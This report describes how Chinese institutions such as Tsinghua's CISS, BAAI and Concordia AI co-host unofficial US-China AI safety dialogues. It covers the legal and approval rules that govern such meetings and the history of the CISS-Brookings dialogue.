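# Chinese Co-Hosts of Unofficial AI Safety Dialogues

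## What is an unofficial AI safety dialogue, and what does a co-convener do?

An unofficial AI safety dialogue is a meeting at which experts from rival states, most often China and the United States, discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, and talks between governments Track I. The participants are scholars, former officials, retired officers, scientists and sometimes company staff. They cannot commit their countries to anything, but they can try out ideas on counterparts they would otherwise rarely meet and tell officials at home what they heard.

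Many of these dialogues have two organizers, one foreign and one Chinese. Three Chinese organizations recur: the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a publicly funded research institute that also builds AI models; and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. A Chinese partner is a co-convener if it shares responsibility for the dialogue's agenda, participants and follow-up. A host institution provides the venue and local permissions, and may have no say in those matters.

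### Official, Track 1.5 and Track II

In an official, or Track I, dialogue, both sides send government representatives who act on instructions. American and Chinese delegations held one in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

A Track 1.5 dialogue brings together non-government experts and officials who attend in a personal capacity. The third in a series that began in 2023 took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026) relays a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society to discuss AI, trade and political trust. CCTV has an interest in showing Beijing as willing to talk, but little reason to misreport who attended.

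A clear example of a Track II dialogue is the one on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met off the record for its eighth meeting, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The two organizers then published a joint text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

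Definitions of Track II differ on whether participants may have government ties, an important question for China. Ryan Hass, a former US official, described it on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) as dialogue between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. That definition makes it hard to classify a researcher employed by a state university or public institute. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, use a looser definition that allows participants to have links to their governments as long as everyone understands that they are speaking in a personal capacity. They expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones, and thought this would limit what some of them could say. This report uses the looser definition, the only one of the two that most China-US meetings could meet.

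Track II and Track 1.5 are not sharply separated in practice. *Survey of Programs on United States-China Relations and Security Issues* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2007) defined them separately but used "Track II" for both to avoid the clumsy double name.

### Seven powers

Guest and his co-authors, writing for a think tank that wanted such meetings to succeed, addressed their advice to "organizers", meaning anyone who organizes, funds or facilitates a dialogue. That term is too broad for a jointly run dialogue, because the work involves at least seven powers that different institutions can hold.

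Choosing the topics comes first because it determines the kind of dialogue. Guest and colleagues recommend a narrow focus on catastrophic risks from misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They prefer to exclude military uses of AI, since people tend to treat national security as a contest that one side must lose. The dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is about AI and national security. Both agendas are defensible, but they require different participants.

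Each partner usually chooses the participants from its own country, and the other may suggest names. One American program director, dissatisfied with this arrangement, told the National Committee that his organization was considering inviting Chinese guests individually because partner institutions too often chose people based on seniority and office politics.

Permissions include visas, leave for employees to attend, and official consent where the subject is sensitive. The organizer mostly has to request these from others. A well-connected institution knows whom to ask and when, but it cannot grant the permission itself. The National Committee's respondents reported that Beijing had made it nearly impossible to include both mainland and Taiwanese experts in a meeting with Americans, and that for some years the Pentagon had approved contacts with the Chinese military only case by case.

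Chinese and American organizations once split costs under what the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations called a "gentleman's agreement". The host side paid all costs inside its own country, and the visiting side paid for international travel. By 2006 this arrangement was starting to break down, as Chinese institutes lost some of their state subsidy and asked their partners to pay more. Some well-funded American organizations preferred to cover part of their own costs in China to keep control over where their delegates stayed, how they travelled and, sometimes, which Chinese participants came.

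Chairing a dialogue includes facilitating the discussion as well as calling on speakers. According to Guest and colleagues, a good facilitator points out when people are talking past each other, supplies technical findings that some participants may not know, and splits a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Whoever does this has some influence over which disagreements the group discusses.

A dialogue may end with a published text, either a summary by the organizers or a consensus statement that participants sign. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers consider publishing one, because it lets experts in each country see that those in the other are worried too. Whoever drafts the text chooses the first wording, and if both conveners must approve it, either can block a sentence.

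Briefing governments afterwards is the least visible of a co-convener's seven tasks and arguably the reason for the other six. American program directors told the National Committee that the personal connections of Chinese think-tank executives ensured that reports of the discussions reached top policymakers, but the directors and their funders needed to believe this. Outsiders cannot easily check who read a report or whether it was fair.

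A co-convener holds a share of most of these powers. The other roles hold one or two. The usual division is roughly this, though any given agreement may depart from it:

| Power | Co-convener | Host institution only | Sponsor | Outside facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Shares the decision | None | Indirect, through what it will fund | May advise |
| Participants | Chooses its own side's | None | Rarely | None |
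| Permissions | Seeks them for its own side | Seeks local ones | None | None |
| Payment | Often a share | Sometimes the room | Most or all | None |
| Chairing | Shares it or delegates it | None | None | Yes |
| Drafting | Shares approval of the text | None | None | May help |
| Briefing | Reports to its own government | None | May receive a report | None |

The sponsor's column is the most likely to mislead, because a foundation can shape a dialogue without ever seeing a draft agenda. Program directors complained to the National Committee that large foundations were becoming more concerned with concrete deliverables, while the directors wanted to spend years building trust. One institution can also fill several roles at once. In practice, an institution is a co-convener if it could remove a topic or a participant from the plan and still be part of the meeting, whereas a mere host that dislikes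 the plan can only withdraw the room.

### Joint hosting before AI

Unofficial US-China dialogues with co-conveners from both countries predate those on AI. The National Committee's survey, which the Ford Foundation commissioned, covers American programs on US-China relations and security that had been active since 2003. The National Committee identified 34 American institutions whose activities included both Americans and Chinese. It defined a "dialogue" as an ongoing series that had both an American and a Chinese organizer, admitted only invited participants and released no recordings or transcripts. It classed events that didn't meet all of these criteria as "conferences".

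By that standard, joint organizing grew quickly. The number of American organizations running bilateral dialogues rose from six in 2003 to 17 in 2006, and the number running multilateral dialogues rose from three to 13. The figure for conferences barely changed, from 18 to 17. Several directors said they were tired of "talking for the sake of talking" at one-off events and wanted lasting partners.

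The National Committee counted only 19 Chinese partners, 16 in Beijing and three in Shanghai. They included universities, think tanks, a ministry, a Communist Party department and the People's Liberation Army. Its co-hosting table lists the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, with seven American programs, the most of any Chinese body. Tsinghua University, which now houses CISS, is listed with four. Ten of the 36 American programs in the table show no Chinese partner. Some of these ran only fellowships or academic exchanges, which the table leaves out, but others met outside China and invited Chinese guests individually. A Chinese partner was therefore common but not strictly necessary, at least for meetings outside China.

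Joint hosting did not protect events from political crises. American organizations' events in China were postponed or cancelled after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the NATO bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of a US reconnaissance plane with a Chinese jet in 2001. The growth recorded in the survey came during the calmer period that followed.

All these findings warrant some caution. The National Committee ran such programs itself and is listed in its own table with four Chinese partners. It relied on what the organizations wrote and said about themselves, and aimed to describe the programs, not to judge whether they worked. An entry in the co-hosting table can cover conferences and delegations as well as dialogues, and doesn't show which partner chose the topics. The survey is solid evidence that the practice is old and widespread, but much weaker evidence on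 whether power was evenly shared.

### How many AI dialogues there are

The best-known count of AI dialogues comes from Concordia AI, which is itself one of the Chinese partners and has argued for more international cooperation on AI safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), it counted eight dialogues since 2022. The count includes both Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues between China and any Western country, as long as they focused on some aspect of AI. Concordia AI seems to have counted series rather than individual meetings, since it treats the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists that began in 2023, as one dialogue although it had already met twice.

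In spring 2024, only two of the eight dialogues were AI safety dialogues in the strict sense, concentrating on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Most participants across the eight were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company representatives. For comparison, Concordia AI put the number of dialogues between the United States and China alone, on all subjects, at more than 40.

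By September 2026 the count had reached 12, according to a second-hand figure from Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Kimmel gives no list or starting date and calls all 12 "Track IIs", so it is unclear whether the total still includes Track 1.5 meetings or how many of the newer dialogues deal with frontier safety. Growth from eight to 12 is plausible, but the figures are too uncertain to calculate a rate from.

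### The official talks alongside

Over the same period the governments' own channel opened, lapsed and reopened:

- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first AI talks, in Geneva, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to create them. Later that year the two sides agree that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with that result.
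- 13–15 May 2026: President Trump visits Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announces an agreement to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects talks within four to eight weeks.
- September 2026: the talks come about two months later than that. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng hold a first AI dialogue in New York as part of a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese state television report carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.
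- 23–25 September 2026: during Xi's state visit to Washington the two sides agree to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, puts the next round in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
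- 20 November 2026: back from a Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen, Bessent tells CNBC that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the account). Eight days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

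Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the November round as upcoming on 24 November, and there appears to have been no public report by early December that it had taken place.

Unofficial dialogues continued during the more than two years between Geneva and New York, when there was no formal government meeting on AI. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings attributes the survival of its own dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. That explanation flatters Brookings as one of the two organizers, but it is consistent with the dates. Siddiqui et al. (2025) describe Track II efforts such as IDAIS as a complement to official steps, though for most of this period there was no official AI dialogue to complement.

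People who meet unofficially may not have a realistic idea of what governments can agree on. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on almost every topic. The sample was small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals, and former negotiators may be too gloomy after years of failed talks. Still, the gap is a reason to ask what happens to a proposal after the experts go home, which depends heavily on who briefs whom.

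## Why do foreign organizers need a Chinese partner?

A foreign non-profit that wants to hold a dialogue in mainland China usually needs a Chinese partner by law. It can avoid that requirement by meeting Chinese experts in another country or online, but many of those experts will still need their employer's permission, and some leading AI researchers at private companies now need the government's permission to travel. A partner can also reassure nervous participants and help find the right ones, though no rule requires this help and the evidence for it is weaker.

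### The law on overseas non-profits

China's law on overseas non-governmental organizations took effect on 1 January 2017 and is administered by the police. It covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits established abroad, but not foreign companies. NPC Observer's page on the law, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, names the Ministry of Public Security as the main drafter and, as of August 2025, lists no amendment after November 2017. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* concludes from official discussions of the law that Beijing sees foreign non-profits primarily as a security issue.

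One of the two ways a foreign group can operate legally in China is to open a representative office. To do so, it must have worked abroad for more than two years and have the approval of a Chinese "organization in charge of operations." The police then have 60 days to decide on the application. Once open, the office must send its supervising organization a plan every December and an audited report every January. That is a lot of administration for a group that holds one meeting a year, and the group still depends on a Chinese institution's approval.

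The alternative is to file a temporary activity, which can last up to a year. The foreign group must then partner with a Chinese state organ, people's organization, public institution or social organization. The partner obtains the necessary approvals and files the papers with the local police at least 15 days before the activity starts. The filing includes the two sides' written agreement and the activity's purpose, place, dates, budget and sources of funding. Any money the foreign group spends in mainland China must go through the partner's bank account. Within 30 days after the activity ends, the two sides must report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

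A foreign group may not operate in mainland China, or pay anyone there to act on its behalf, unless it has registered an office or filed its planned activity with the authorities. If it does, the police can stop the activity, confiscate property and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. A Chinese organization that knowingly cooperates faces the same penalties, so potential partners have good reason to be cautious. The foreign group can also be barred from working in the mainland for five years.

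The law also limits what a meeting can be about. Its list of permitted fields includes science and education but not diplomacy or defence. The law bans political activities and threats to national security without defining either. A meeting on technical AI safety fits easily under science, while one on military AI is harder to place. Such a meeting is still possible, since ChinaFile includes international relations among the fields in which foreign groups have filed activities or opened offices.

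### Could a company be the partner?

A company cannot be the partner, according to the Beijing police. ChinaFile quotes an official from their foreign NGO office who told foreign groups in November 2018 that partners "can't be individuals or enterprises". ChinaFile belongs to the Asia Society, which takes part in US-China dialogues and so has an interest in getting such rules right. The official made the remark at an information event eight years ago, but it follows from the four categories of partner in the law. Zhejiang A&F University's conference rules of June 2024 repeat those categories.

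The official's examples of public institutions included schools under government ministries, a description that fits Tsinghua. Whether BAAI and Concordia AI qualify depends on how they are registered. "Social enterprise" is not one of the four categories, so a self-described social enterprise can be the partner only if its legal form is. The law does not prevent a company from suggesting speakers or providing translation for an event that a qualified partner has filed.

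It is not always obvious whether an event needs a filing. Officials told ChinaFile's researchers that they consider whether the foreign group is paying, whether it will publicize the event, and whether the foreigners are acting in its name. A group that pays nothing may still have to file. A non-profit that puts its name on a two-day dialogue is therefore more likely to need a filing than an American scientist who gives a talk in Beijing in a personal capacity.

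In practice, the difficulty is often finding a partner. ChinaFile, whose information dates mostly from 2018 and early 2019, knew of no case in which the police had openly rejected a filing because of its content, though they did turn away groups that missed the 15-day deadline. Filings were more likely to stall because no partner was willing, or because the partner's supervising body would not approve the activity. Outsiders rarely learn why. One foreign group spent several weeks and more than $1,000 on the documents. Even so, HRIC (2020), a statement by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, counted 2,895 temporary filings since the law took effect.

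### The academic exception

Article 53 of the law exempts foreign schools, hospitals, natural science and engineering research institutes and academic organizations when they cooperate with similar bodies in mainland China. Separate state rules govern this cooperation, but the ban on political activities still applies.

ChinaFile reads the law's exemption as requiring both sides to be of the same type, such as a foreign university and a Chinese one. The official English text lists the types without pairing them, so a foreign university working with a Chinese research institute might also be exempt. Think tanks have a weaker claim to the exemption because the law names them among the organizations it covers, although it does not define "academic organization". A laboratory that does technical AI safety research has a stronger claim than the foundation that funds it.

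The exception applies only to exchanges with a Chinese institution, so foreign organizers of a dialogue still need a Chinese counterpart. Conferences still require separate approval.

### Approval of conferences

Chinese universities need government approval to host an international conference. According to an undated summary of the national rules at the China University of Mining and Technology, the State Council, China's cabinet, approves major conferences and the Ministry of Education approves ordinary ones. A social science meeting counts as major with 100 foreign guests or 400 participants in total, and a natural science meeting with 300 or 800. A small meeting can also count as major if it touches on China's core interests or a highly sensitive issue. The Ministry of Education must consult the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in writing about any meeting that covers a sensitive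 topic or includes guests such as Western legislators.

The approving authority depends on the host. For example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences approves ordinary conferences at its own institutes, according to its rules on conference funding.

Tsinghua University's approval procedure, which seems to date from the pandemic, is the most relevant because Tsinghua houses CISS. It covers any meeting in the mainland with participants from two or more countries, including online meetings. The organizers may not announce or promise a meeting before it is approved. They must get the application to the higher authority at least three months before the planned announcement, or four months if the meeting is major or sensitive. They submit the topics, a timetable, the funding sources, and the names, employers and positions of Chinese and foreign participants. If an overseas non-profit attends or sponsors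 the meeting, they must add a profile of it.

Two of Tsinghua's conditions are awkward for unofficial dialogues. First, a meeting counts as major if a current or former foreign official of vice-ministerial rank or above attends, and Track II organizers like to invite former officials. Second, the theme, size, place and dates are more or less fixed after approval, and changing any of them requires a new application two months before the original date. A foreign co-convener that wants to add a topic late may therefore be told, quite possibly truthfully, that it is impossible.

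Other universities publish similar rules with different details:

- Peking University's rules, revised in September 2022, require four months' notice for an ordinary conference and one month for an online one. The department's Communist Party secretary reviews the plan for its academic content, ideology and secrecy before it goes to the university's leadership and the Education Ministry.
- Peking University's application guide adds that there should generally be no more than five Chinese participants for each foreign one.
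- The university's School of International Studies told its staff in December 2019 to apply six months ahead. As a rule, they were not to invite serving foreign officials, military personnel or embassy staff, which would make a Track 1.5 meeting there difficult.
- Wuzheng (2022), in *Management of international conferences organized by Jiangxi Institute of Fashion*, sets out the rules of a less prominent institution. Organizers must describe a foreign co-organizer's "attitude toward China", and in principle may not set up fixed annual or rotating meetings with foreigners. Tsinghua's continuing dialogue with Brookings suggests that not every university applies such a restriction.

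The rules also differ on meetings between only two countries, such as a purely US-China dialogue. Tsinghua's procedure covers them, but Changzhou University's rules of January 2025 and the provincial definition published by Nanjing Forestry University exclude them from the procedure for international conferences. An organizer therefore cannot assume that what one host was allowed to do will be possible at another.

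### Trips abroad and online meetings

Academics who travel abroad for work go through another approval process. *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang, 2022), a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, describes how staff apply to their institution's international office, and sometimes to a government authority, for each activity with foreigners. Under Education Ministry rules from 2015, a trip to one country could last at most five days and a group could include at most six people. Zhang traces these limits to Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and waste, and argues that Beijing wants to set the terms of exchanges rather than reduce their number.

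This system did not cover online meetings until 2020. On 20 August of that year, Peking University told staff and students to apply at least 15 days before joining an online conference run by foreigners. In HRIC's translation of the notice, attendance is treated as a trip to the organizer's country. Applicants must submit an invitation or meeting notice stating the theme, topics and agenda, but are not asked for a list of participants. HRIC, which campaigns against such restrictions, warned that the rule would discourage scholars from discussing sensitive subjects. It gave no examples of scholars who had been refused, but it was writing only six days after the notice. Zhang found nearly identical wording at several other universities and suspected central coordination, but found no government document ordering it.

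Zhang's evidence on how academics experience these controls comes from published commentary, mostly by scholars in the social sciences and humanities. Jia Qingguo, a former dean at Peking University, complained in 2021 that the controls had gone beyond reasonable limits. Jia said some institutions required staff to get approval before meeting any foreigner, bring a colleague, and write a report afterwards. Other scholars said the work did nothing for their careers. Critics who publish in China probably understate the problem, but those who write about it may also be the people it affects most. Zhang thinks natural scientists face less political interference but more concern about technology leaks, and AI safety researchers could face both.

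### What has changed by 2026

Since 2019 universities have been able to grant some approvals themselves, while controls on technology experts have become stricter. That year the Education Ministry allowed leading universities to approve their own staff's foreign travel, but not conferences. Zhang cautions that a nervous university administration can be as strict as a ministry. The notice required to host an online conference has also fallen, at least at Peking University, from the three months Zhang reported to one month under the university's 2022 rules.

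The conference approval system remains in place. Changzhou University's 2025 rules require organizers to give three to four months' notice, submit a list of foreign invitees and a background file on foreign co-organizers, and check papers for political errors. *Important Notice on Major Academic Events* (2026), from the Chinese-British university XJTLU, reminded staff in March that international events still needed approval. It is unclear whether Peking University still enforces its 15-day rule for joining online meetings.

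The most important change for AI dialogues affects company employees. Leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad since early 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese site, relayed the same report and added that similar limits had previously applied mainly to state company executives, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics. By September, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and said the requirement was not a blanket ban.

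New national rules on entry and exit also took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they include exit bans for citizens considered a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. According to Newtalk, breaching the rules on export controls or technology trade can lead to such a ban. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site relaying a report by Japan's Kyodo agency, noted that it isn't clear how the authorities will enforce this. Even engineers who aren't on any list may find foreign conferences less attractive.

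### A meeting of 40 people, in three places

Suppose a foreign non-profit without an office in China plans a two-day meeting on AI safety. It will pay the costs and invite 20 Chinese experts and 20 from several other countries. Eight of the Chinese experts work at Tsinghua, six at other universities and six at AI companies.

If the meeting takes place in Beijing with Tsinghua as the partner, the process runs roughly as follows:

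1. The non-profit and Tsinghua sign an agreement on the purpose, dates and money.
2. A Tsinghua department enters the agenda, both participant lists and the non-profit's profile in the university's system. The department's foreign affairs and secrecy officers review them, followed by the university's international office.
3. Tsinghua sends the application to the Education Ministry. If the topic or a guest is sensitive, the ministry consults the Foreign Ministry or another ministry.
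4. After approval, the organizers announce the meeting and send the invitations that foreign guests need for their visas.
5. At least 15 days before the meeting, Tsinghua files it with the Beijing police. The non-profit transfers its money to Tsinghua's account.
6. Within 30 days of the end, the partners report to the police. Tsinghua also sends in a summary of the conference.

If the guests need three months to plan their travel, the application must be ready more than six months before the meeting. Including a former deputy minister on the foreign list would raise this to at least seven months. The Chinese participants from elsewhere may also need their employers' consent, but the company researchers do not have to leave the country.

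China's non-profit law covers only activities in the mainland, so it does not apply to a meeting in Singapore. The foreign group needs no Chinese partner or Chinese approval for the event itself, but it must meet Singapore's requirements. Each Chinese academic applies to their employer for permission to travel. A two-day meeting fits within the five-day limit, but eight people from Tsinghua would exceed the group limit of six if the 2015 rules still apply. The main uncertainty is whether the government will let the most senior company researchers attend. Paying a Beijing institute to select and prepare the Chinese delegation could also cause problems for the organizers, because that work would take place in the mainland.

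If the non-profit runs the meeting online from abroad, nobody needs permission to travel. The academics may still need their universities' approval, and Peking University's rule requires 15 days' notice. The non-profit law does not mention online meetings. It probably does not cover one that a foreign group runs entirely from abroad. But in 2020 HRIC raised a related question about webinars run by foreign groups already registered in China, and did not find an answer. If a Chinese university co-hosts the meeting, the university's conference rules also apply.

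| | Beijing | Singapore | Online, run from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese partner | Required | Not required | Probably not required |
| Chinese approval of the event | Tsinghua and the Education Ministry, plus a police filing | None | None, unless a Chinese institution co-hosts |
| Chinese academics | Employer's consent may be needed | Employer approves the trip | Employer may have to approve attendance |
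| Company researchers | No exit permission | Government permission for some | No exit permission |
| Notice | Six months or more | Depends on the employers | 15 days at Peking University |

Organizers have less paperwork when they hold a meeting in Singapore or online, but only because each Chinese participant has to handle it with their own employer. For a meeting in Beijing, the Chinese partner submits one large application for the event. The tighter exit controls of 2026 make Beijing more attractive for any dialogue that wants engineers from Chinese AI companies to attend.

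### Legal standing, political cover and a network

The partner in this example provides three things, but only one of them, legal standing, is legally required. A non-profit with no office in China and no academic exemption cannot hold the Beijing meeting without a qualified partner to file it. This requirement applies only to meetings held in China. The law requires a written agreement but does not require the partner to choose the topics or guests. In practice, the partner gains influence over both because it must submit the agenda and guest lists under its own name.

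Political cover means that participants can justify having attended. Zhang cites the scholar Wang Wen, who wrote that Chinese academics avoid sensitive international debates partly because officials, colleagues or social media users may attack them for what they say. A well-known host and an approved programme give participants an answer if someone later asks why they met foreigners. Changzhou University's rules also make whoever organizes a conference responsible for it, which moves some of the risk from the guests to the host. This suggests that cover matters, but interviews with participants would be needed to show how many would have stayed away without it.

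The cover a Chinese partner provides also brings supervision. Organizers at Tsinghua must sign a pledge to keep track of what delegates say and to report leaks or sensitive content to the university. If the conference deals with sensitive matters, Chinese speakers need a certificate from their employer that their papers contain nothing secret or sensitive. Scientists may feel less free to speak at such a meeting, even if they feel safer attending it.

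A personal network helps organizers find people who are knowledgeable and willing to talk, and whom officials listen to, but no rule requires a partner to have one. ChinaFile notes that no official list of approved partners exists, so a newcomer may need contacts just to find an institution willing to file the event. Zhang observes that many formal partnerships grew out of personal relationships, even though a 1981 Chinese code of conduct forbids officials to form such relationships with foreigners. The best network may belong to a company or individual that cannot legally be the partner, while a university that can file the event may know few AI safety researchers. A foreign non-profit may then need one Chinese organization to file the event and another to help find guests.

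## How does Tsinghua's CISS run its AI dialogue with Brookings?

CISS and the Brookings Institution have run a joint Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. CISS is a co-convener, since it assembles the Chinese team, shares the chairing and publishes its own results. It rarely hosts, because the two usually meet outside China. Both have published a good deal about the dialogue and have an interest in showing that it was worthwhile.

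### CISS and its leaders

The centre was founded on 7 November 2018, according to its own profile in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Its chair in the early years was Fu Ying, a career diplomat who had been ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, a vice foreign minister, and later chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Foreign think tanks and Chinese officials therefore already knew the new centre's chair.

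Da Wei, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, now directs CISS. Xiao Qian, a deputy director, has taken part in the Brookings dialogue since it began and often speaks for the Chinese team in public. CISS does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, which gives it regular access to officials. It also runs a similar China-Europe dialogue on AI with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organization.

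### How the dialogue began

Three people involved in the dialogue explained its origins in a public Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao, who gave the most specific account, said CISS held a special session on AI at the July 2019 World Peace Forum, an annual security conference hosted by Tsinghua. Afterwards, Brookings asked the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, whether they could set up a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place three months later. The automated transcript garbles the chair's name, but the description fits Fu Ying.

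Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said it began because people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race around 2018, but the two countries had little contact on the subject. In such a race, each state builds up its forces because it sees the other doing so, until they stumble into a war that neither wanted. Meserole also believed that norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between the two Cold War superpowers first and then spread, and he hoped that AI norms would develop the same way.

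Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, traced it to a conversation with "a very senior leader" late in the last decade. All three accounts could be true. Xiao's is the most useful for understanding the role of a Chinese partner, because in it the Americans make the request. Brookings had a topic but needed someone well connected in Beijing to agree.

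### Fourteen rounds, mostly abroad

By June 2026 the partners had held 14 rounds. Little is public about the first eight, some of which took place online during the pandemic. The later rounds are better documented, mainly in CISS's own notices, which range from CISS (2024) on the Bali round to CISS (2026) on the latest round in Munich.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
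| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, AI companies, the official talks, a crisis simulation |
| 11 | Between June 2024 and January 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Ranking AI risks, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

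The February rounds coincide with the Munich Security Conference, which already brings many security experts to the city. Meeting abroad also avoids bureaucratic delay. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Having a former official of that rank attend would probably make a meeting at Tsinghua a "major" conference, which takes longer to approve. The partners have still held some talks in China, and the webinar's moderator recalled early conversations in Beijing.

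Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, name Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, as funders of the dialogue in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a spring 2024 Brookings article. In their accounts, neither partner gives the amounts or says whether the grants pay for the Chinese team's travel.

Private money suits both sides, because a grant from either government would have raised questions. But Forrest is not neutral, since Forrest's company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore to China and would suffer badly from a conflict. At the webinar, Forrest promoted the slogan "no harm to citizens" for military AI. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* presents a framework that Sisson, a Brookings scholar, wrote for the dialogue, and the framework's central aim is also to prevent harm to civilians. This may be a coincidence,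 since the laws of war have the same aim, but it is also consistent with a sponsor's influence.

### Who decides what

Each side seems to choose its own team, although neither has published a rule saying so. Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet among themselves between rounds, and not all of them attend every round. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 team members and adds that a few others "prefer not to be identified."

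Nine of the 17 hold a post or fellowship at CISS. The rest include two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, a military lawyer, and a department head from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Most are scholars of security or international relations. Only one, a specialist in human-computer interaction, clearly works in a technical field, and none is listed as an employee of an AI company.

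The American side has disclosed less about its full membership, but accounts of the rounds mention scholars from Brookings, MIT and Stanford's Hoover Institution. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic took part in Bali. At the Bali session on the two countries' AI companies, the American speaker worked for an AI company, while the Chinese speaker, Lu Chuanying, worked for a Shanghai think tank. Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, which belongs to the Pentagon, co-moderated another session. Because of Kerr's affiliation, the American team also did not meet Hass's strict definition of Track II, which requires that participants have no government affiliation.

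The partners divide the chairing fairly evenly. According to CISS, Kerr and Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, ran the Bali session on terminology. A Chinese lawyer chaired the session on the official talks, and Hass chaired the one on the dialogue's next phase. Kahl and Chen Qi, a CISS deputy director, gave the closing remarks. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports remarks by Kahl and Da Wei at the Dubai meeting.

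Less is known about how the two sides agree on topics, but participants described two methods at the Brookings webinar. In the early rounds, each side circulated memos before the meeting. Meserole thought the most valuable memos were about how AI systems fail. If each side believes the other is rushing ahead without understanding these failures, it has a reason to cut corners too. A memo showing that the other side does understand them weakens that reason.

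The second method is to take turns proposing crisis scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At some in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts then played on the same team. Schneider said the scenarios each side chose revealed what it feared most.

The dialogue had a few years of privacy before the partners published anything about it. Even now, several important matters are not public:

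- the written agreement between the partners, if there is one, and the budget
- whether either side can reject a topic or a member of the other's team
- the memos and most of the scenarios
- what each side tells its government after a round

CISS and Brookings chair the dialogue jointly and alternate scenarios, which suggests that CISS could refuse a topic without leaving the dialogue. But neither partner has described a disagreement over the agenda, so outsiders can't tell how such a dispute would end.

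### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is its work on terminology. Early on, the participants found that they lacked agreed definitions for important terms. Xiao said they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. According to the CISS interim report, the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides reached a "joint interpretation" of 25.

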